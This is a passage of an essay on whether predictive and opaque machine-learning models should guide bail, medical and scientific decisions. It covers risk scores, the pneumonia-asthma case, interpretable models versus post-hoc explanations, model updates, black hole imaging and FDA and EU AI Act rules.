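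Their argument doesn't cover MASAI's AI, which looks for cancer that is already present, so its success is not a counterexample. The PSA is closer to the kind of tool they criticize. They report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the score, so courts detain too many people. The Dane County trial also found that the PSA was too harsh, though it did not test whether this difference in rates was the reason.

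Leaving the final decision to a person may not solve these problems. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a college admissions experiment in which reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This is reassuring if the choice of model is arbitrary, but it does not show that the reviewers noticed either model's mistakes.

### The comparison with human decisions

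Defenders of prediction reply that a model should be compared with the human decisions it would replace. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a review of 136 comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgment. The rules were clearly more accurate than the experts in 46% of the comparisons, about equally accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%.

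Recht argues that the advantage of statistical rules over human judgment follows almost automatically from judging both by their average accuracy. Suppose 70% of prisoners with identical records reoffend after release. Predicting that all of them will reoffend is right 70% of the time, and nobody with only those records can do better. A person can beat the rule by noticing something that is not in the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. But people will beat the rule on average only if they notice such facts often enough to make up for their other mistakes.

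Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, apply that reply to the New York City bail decisions described earlier. Judges there jailed about 10% of defendants with almost no risk of missing court or reoffending, and released nearly half of some groups with a risk as high as 80%. In a simulation, an algorithm could have jailed up to 40% fewer people without increasing missed court dates or reoffending.

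Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges who saw the algorithm's advice would achieve only a quarter of this gain. On that assumption, they estimate that New York would jail about 1,000 fewer people a year and save $34.5 million, far more than they expect the algorithm to cost. They acknowledge that nobody can know how judges will respond to the algorithm until they use it, and they present the figures as a reason for more research, not for immediate adoption. In Dane County, the judge's decisions did not measurably improve, although that trial used a different score in a different court.

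Human decisions are therefore a fair comparison, but comparing accuracy is not enough, because doctors can also make self-fulfilling predictions by withdrawing treatment from patients they expect to die. A widely used model could repeat one such mistake in hundreds of hospitals, whereas doctors who disagree with one another would treat some of these patients and learn whether they survived. It is more useful to compare the outcomes of different ways of deciding, including the current one.

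Wang and colleagues add that there are alternatives to both a person's judgment and a predictor. A college could pick at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and a court could help defendants attend their hearings instead of jailing those it expects to miss them. A trial that compared only judges with and without a risk score would not show whether helping defendants attend works better than either.

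## Whether accuracy alone justifies use

A model can do well in every kind of test described so far and still be *opaque*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Usually the model combines too many numbers to follow, but sometimes its owner keeps it secret. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about whether good results are enough to justify relying on an opaque model, especially when a mistake could damage someone's health or take away their freedom.

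### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the case for accuracy in 2019. He argues that people expect experts to explain their advice because they are thinking of fields such as structural engineering, where an engineer can calculate why a bridge will hold. Doctors, by contrast, prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works.

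Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

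London adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly how. Insisting on a model that people can understand can also lead to missed diagnoses if that model is less accurate. If an opaque model would detect 90% of the 500 cancers in a screening programme and an understandable one 86%, the understandable one would miss 20 more.

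London wants more than a good held-out score, though. He thinks hospitals should use a model only for the task they have validated it for, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards. Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted with little independent evidence, would not have met this standard.

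The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a randomised trial of lithium shows that the drug causes the improvement, whereas a held-out test shows only that a model's outputs match the outcomes in a set of records. That match can disappear when a hospital changes its equipment or the way it treats patients, so hospitals need to retest a model more often than a drug whose chemistry stays the same.

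### Signs of reliability beyond a test score

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a more general theory called *computational reliabilism*, which holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. The person does not need to know how the algorithm works internally.

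A good track record is not enough, because the theory requires a tendency to be right in suitable cases, including future ones. Durán looks for evidence of this tendency in three places:

- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, validation against real data, careful handling of errors, and methods that have worked well before.
- *Scientific practice* includes the skills of the people who build and use the algorithm, and how well it incorporates established knowledge.
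- *Social scrutiny* includes other researchers' attempts to repeat, test and criticise the results.

One of Durán's examples is a model with excellent technical performance but little else to support its predictions. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who were wanted or convicted from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the model connected its two categories with research on either.

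Someone who cares only about validation could also reject the model, because a conviction is only a proxy for crime and the two sets of photographs may differ in ways unrelated to crime. Retraining on random labels cannot detect either problem. The example shows that a high score is not enough, but it doesn't show that we need Durán's whole theory to see why.

Researchers used a system built by the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the prediction. An error rate calculated from past cases would not have revealed this risk.

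Durán acknowledges offering no rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another. The definition also doesn't specify which cases "most of the time" refers to, and a model can be right about most patients but dangerously wrong about one group.

### The pneumonia model

A project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and return to its data 20 years later. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

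They were alarmed by a rule in a less accurate model that people could read. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had a lower risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

A model can score better on a held-out test and still be more dangerous to use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 250 would have died at home. On the hospital's records, a model that gives each patient a 5% risk of death has an average squared error of 0.0475. A model that gives each patient a 25% risk has a higher error, 0.0875, even though 25% is the figure the hospital needs when deciding whom to send home. If the hospital acted on the first model and sent all 1,000 patients home, 200 more would die.

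More records from the same hospitals would only confirm the 5%. Running the model without showing doctors its predictions would confirm it too, because doctors would still send these patients to intensive care.

The team could have repaired this fault in the neural networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single number that the team could see and change.

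For their own study, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It adds up separate contributions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk of death and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each curve $f_j$ shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of inputs. The model had 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to look at all of them.

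The asthma pattern appeared again. Similar patterns appeared for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the researchers' view that the 1990s network had probably learned patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed, because the older readable model contained no rules about them. The original team therefore had good reason to worry about hidden faults.

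Repairing a term is simple arithmetic. If the other terms add up to −2.2, an asthma term of −0.5 gives a predicted risk of 6%. Deleting the term raises the predicted risk to 10%, and changing the term to +0.5 raises it to 15%. But it is hard to tell from the records which value is right, because they contain few patients with asthma who were treated like everyone else. Experts have to choose the value, and a correct choice may worsen the model's score on the held-out records.

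The readable model was at least as accurate as its modern competitors. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for another method that combines many decision trees.

London draws a different lesson from the case. In London's view, the model correctly predicted who was likely to die under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction to answer a different question. Caruana partly agrees. Slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Durán's explanation is that doctors expect such a model to compare patients who receive the same care.

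The remaining disagreement is about how a hospital would discover the problem. London would have the hospital run a trial, which could have revealed the danger, but perhaps only after some patients had been harmed. The 1990s team had planned a trial but was unwilling to begin one with a model it could not inspect. Reading the rules exposed the problem before any patient was at risk. But this works only for patterns that surprise the reader. If a model learns something false that sounds medically sensible, a doctor may read it and approve.

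### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. What makes a model readable depends on the field. A readable model may use only a few inputs, for example, or a doctor may require that the predicted risk never falls as a certain measurement rises.

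Rudin's main claim is that people can usually use an interpretable model without losing accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used by American courts, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well.

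A readable model can end up more accurate, because people who understand it can find faults in the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The large gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining the models.

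Simple models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, the chance that a form with 130 items contains at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%. With two items it is 2%. Not every error changes the score, but Rudin reports that typing mistakes in COMPAS forms have sometimes affected bail decisions.

Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will give that seriousness too little weight.

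The evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes mostly from data that fit in a table. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model, but her experience is mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Deep learning has large advantages in recognising images. Rudin thinks developers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but it is unclear how much a radiologist could learn from reading one.

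Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues used their method to predict from 3,956 inputs which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model, with an AUC of 0.783, was almost exactly as accurate as the best opaque model they tried, but it had 4,456 terms. They could show which terms mattered most for a particular patient, but no doctor would read all of them, so a fault like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the terms that rarely matter.

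### Reasons that people can contest

Another objection to relying on accuracy would hold even if opaque models were always more accurate. A person who is refused bail or a loan has a claim to know why, so that they can point out a mistake or argue that the reason is unfair. Knowing that the model is right about 95% of people does not help them show that it is wrong in their case.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, generally favour accuracy but would give up some of it for certain medical decisions. To detect irregular heartbeats, they think a more accurate opaque model is better than a less accurate readable one. To decide which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a readable model with rules set in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate, for the sake of procedural fairness.

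All patients want the same thing from a heart monitor, a correct diagnosis. But patients who need dialysis compete for it, and those who are denied it have reason to ask whether the rule that excluded them was fair.

How much of the model people need to understand depends on what they want to contest. A defendant looking for a typing error needs to see only the information the court entered. A bank might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have lent to someone who earned £45,000 but was otherwise the same. The bank can check this by running the model again with the higher income, even if the model is opaque. But to argue that the model gives income too much weight in general, the applicant needs to know how it treats everyone, and a single comparison cannot show that.

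*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it and help patients make an informed choice. Doctors may also be legally liable for the result.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers try to avoid the choice by keeping the opaque model and adding a *post-hoc explanation*. This is typically a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first one's outputs, or a heat map highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

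Rudin, like Babic and colleagues, objects that a simple model cannot explain an opaque one with complete accuracy. If the two always matched, the opaque model would be unnecessary. A simple model that matches the opaque one in 90% of cases explains the other 10% incorrectly, and the user usually cannot tell which cases those are.

Even an imitation that gives the right outputs may reach them differently from the original model. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a simple model could use race to imitate a risk score fairly well, even if the score itself never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistakenly concluded from such an analysis that COMPAS depends on race. A score can treat Black people unfairly without using race as an input, as the health-care predictor did, so whether COMPAS is unfair to Black defendants is a separate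 question.

Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps of a dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that people feel they understand the model better but do not. They add that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation, and that an inaccurate explanation can mislead people investigating a mistake. They would rather have regulators require well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients and recommend thorough validation on the developers' own data and elsewhere. According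 to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing models for flaws and biases. An auditor can treat an explanation as a clue and test it, which is hard for a doctor to do while a patient is waiting.

Defenders of explainable AI reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can improve users' practical understanding of how a model behaves, make doctors who work with it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. Experiments can test the claim that explanations make doctors more accurate.

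### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments so far provide little evidence that explanations help. Hatherley cites a 2018 study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. In a 2021 study that Hatherley also cites, adding explanations to a model sometimes worsened overall performance.

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 comparison of seven heat-map methods with human experts on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays. The maps were worse than the experts at picking out signs of disease. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The study tested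 the maps themselves, so it does not show whether doctors who see them make more mistakes.

Making a model readable does not guarantee that its users will catch its errors, which is a problem for supporters of readable models as well as supporters of added explanations. In another experiment, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how a simple model calculated its price, while others saw only the price. Those who could see the calculation were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not doctors reading a model of their own specialty, so the result may not apply to cases like the asthma rule.

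*A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026) says that researchers still have not systematically evaluated how well explanations work for people without technical training.

An experiment on whether explanations help doctors use a model must count both the errors and the correct answers that the doctors overrule. Suppose doctors make yes-or-no diagnoses in 100 cases with help from a model that is wrong in 20 of them. Without explanations, they overrule 8 of its 20 errors and 4 of its 80 correct answers, so 84 of their diagnoses are correct. With explanations, they overrule 12 errors but also 10 correct answers, which leaves 82. The explanations helped them catch more errors but made them less accurate overall. An experiment that measured only whether doctors trusted the model more would miss both effects. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and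 human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) points out that an explanation can be persuasive while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

### When a user disagrees with the model

Suppose a doctor recommends one treatment and an opaque model recommends another. If a colleague disagreed, the doctor could ask why. Hatherley calls the difficulty of deciding how far to trust the model in such a case the *reconciliation problem*. Computational reliabilism suggests simply following whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the model.

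When a model and a doctor disagree, it is difficult to know which is right. Suppose both give yes-or-no diagnoses for 1,000 patients, and the model correctly diagnoses 900 and the doctor 850. They disagree about 150 patients, and the model is right in 100 of these cases. Someone who followed the model whenever the two disagreed would therefore be right two-thirds of the time.

But perhaps 30 of the 150 patients had already had lung surgery, and the doctor was right about 24 of them. For a new patient who has had such surgery, the doctor looks more reliable on the same records. Hatherley objects that reliability can be compared for the whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, that the results can differ, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one level.

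A hospital could make this choice better informed by recording each case in which a doctor's judgment differed from the model's prediction, finding out later which was right, and looking for types of patient for whom the doctors do better. It should confirm any pattern on new cases, because a search through many small groups will find some in which the doctors did better by luck.

Partial knowledge of the model can also help. If the doctor knows that the model receives no information about surgery, they have a reason to give their own judgment more weight for these patients. To know this, the doctor needs only a list of the model's inputs, which developers can provide even for an opaque model. With a readable model, the doctor could also see how heavily it relies on the measurements that surgery affects.

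### When the model changes

Updates make the problem harder because doctors may also have to choose between two versions of a model. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for when experts cannot explain why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Ordinary post-hoc explanations do not help because they describe only the current version.

A better average score does not show which version is right about a particular patient. Suppose the old version was right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new one is right on 930. The new version corrects 75 of the old one's 100 errors but gets 45 cases wrong that the old one got right. Its *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that it also gets right, is 855/900, or 95%.

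Developers can try to keep compatibility high so that doctors have less to relearn, and hospitals can examine the new errors before switching versions. If the model is made of separate curves, a doctor can compare the old and new curves for asthma directly. With an opaque model, the hospital can find changes only by running both versions on the same cases, so it may miss changes that affect patients unlike those in its test.

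Hatherley argues that it is fair to hold unexplained changes of advice against a model, even though people make them too, because people can answer questions about why their advice has changed. A single model can also influence millions of decisions, while an expert usually affects far fewer.

### Trusting opaque methods in astronomy

Scientists sometimes have good reasons to trust a model they cannot follow. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) study the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that released the first direct image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. The telescopes record only a sparse sample of the incoming radio waves, so many different images fit the same data. The analysis is also slow, and machine learning could reduce the delay. The 2019 image used 2017 data, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021.

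More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, and researchers used these to train a classifier. It then flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. They did not need to know how the classifier worked, because they could look at every trail it proposed. But their checks did not show how many trails it had missed.

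Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such methods:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of biases that the method may introduce.
- They have tested the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- Its results agree with those of independent methods.

Observing a known black hole again at a similar resolution can meet the first three, which are enough in that case. Where there are no established results to test against, researchers need agreement between independent methods instead.

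Even a large training set can be too narrow. In one study, a model learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, with an error of about 10%. It failed when researchers applied it to galaxies from a different simulation program.

The conditions also rule out part of the output of PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced an image about twice as sharp as the original of the black hole in the galaxy M87. PRIMO used 30,720 simulated snapshots to learn which fine details tend to accompany which larger features, then added details finer than the telescopes could resolve. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider these details reliable, because no independent observation can currently check them. PRIMO's estimate of the black hole's mass also comes partly from the 2019 analysis, so agreement with the earlier image is weaker evidence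 than it seems.

PRIMO does not use a deep neural network, and its method is relatively easy to follow. The asteroid classifier is far more opaque but easier to trust. Trust in these cases depends on whether anyone can check the output independently.

The same distinction is useful in medicine. If an opaque model flags a mammogram, radiologists can examine the image and order a biopsy before treatment starts. If a model recommends sending a pneumonia patient home, the first sign of a mistake may be that the patient gets worse. Doctors may also have to decide the same night, while astronomers can wait to publish an image they doubt.

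### What regulators require

American and European rules reflect different sides of this dispute. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular *context of use*, which resembles London's demand that hospitals validate a model for a specific task. The evidence a company needs depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft does not require readable models.

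Medical devices follow different rules. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that many of the AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market used opaque models. Most had been cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing product, which does not usually require a clinical trial. This is much weaker evidence than London and Babic's group want in place of explanations.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including some used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

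Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision rather than banning opaque models. A bank could use an opaque model if it could still say truthfully what the decision was based on, but an unreliable post-hoc explanation might not be enough. The article does not generally cover AI that doctors use as a diagnostic device. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 needs to check the current timetable.

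### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. Developers can measure how much accuracy they lose by using a readable model for a particular task if they put equal effort into a readable and an opaque model and test both on the same new cases. Using an old, simple method as the only readable candidate would exaggerate the loss, as the pneumonia data show. Experiments can also establish whether doctors catch more errors with a readable model, an added explanation, or only a record of where the model tends to fail.

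Evidence cannot show how much accuracy is worth giving up for a model whose reasons people can contest. Suppose an opaque model for allocating dialysis machines would save 53 of every 100 patients treated, and a readable one would save 50. A trial could measure that difference, but the hospital would still have to judge whether letting every excluded patient see and challenge the rule justifies three more deaths per 100 patients treated.

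Even people who value accuracy above all should care who bears the errors, since two models that each save 53 patients may fail different groups. The number of lives saved should also matter to those who think everyone is owed a reason for a decision, because few would demand a reason no matter how many people died as a result. Patients have a particular claim to be heard on this question because they benefit from accurate decisions and also have to live with decisions they cannot challenge.
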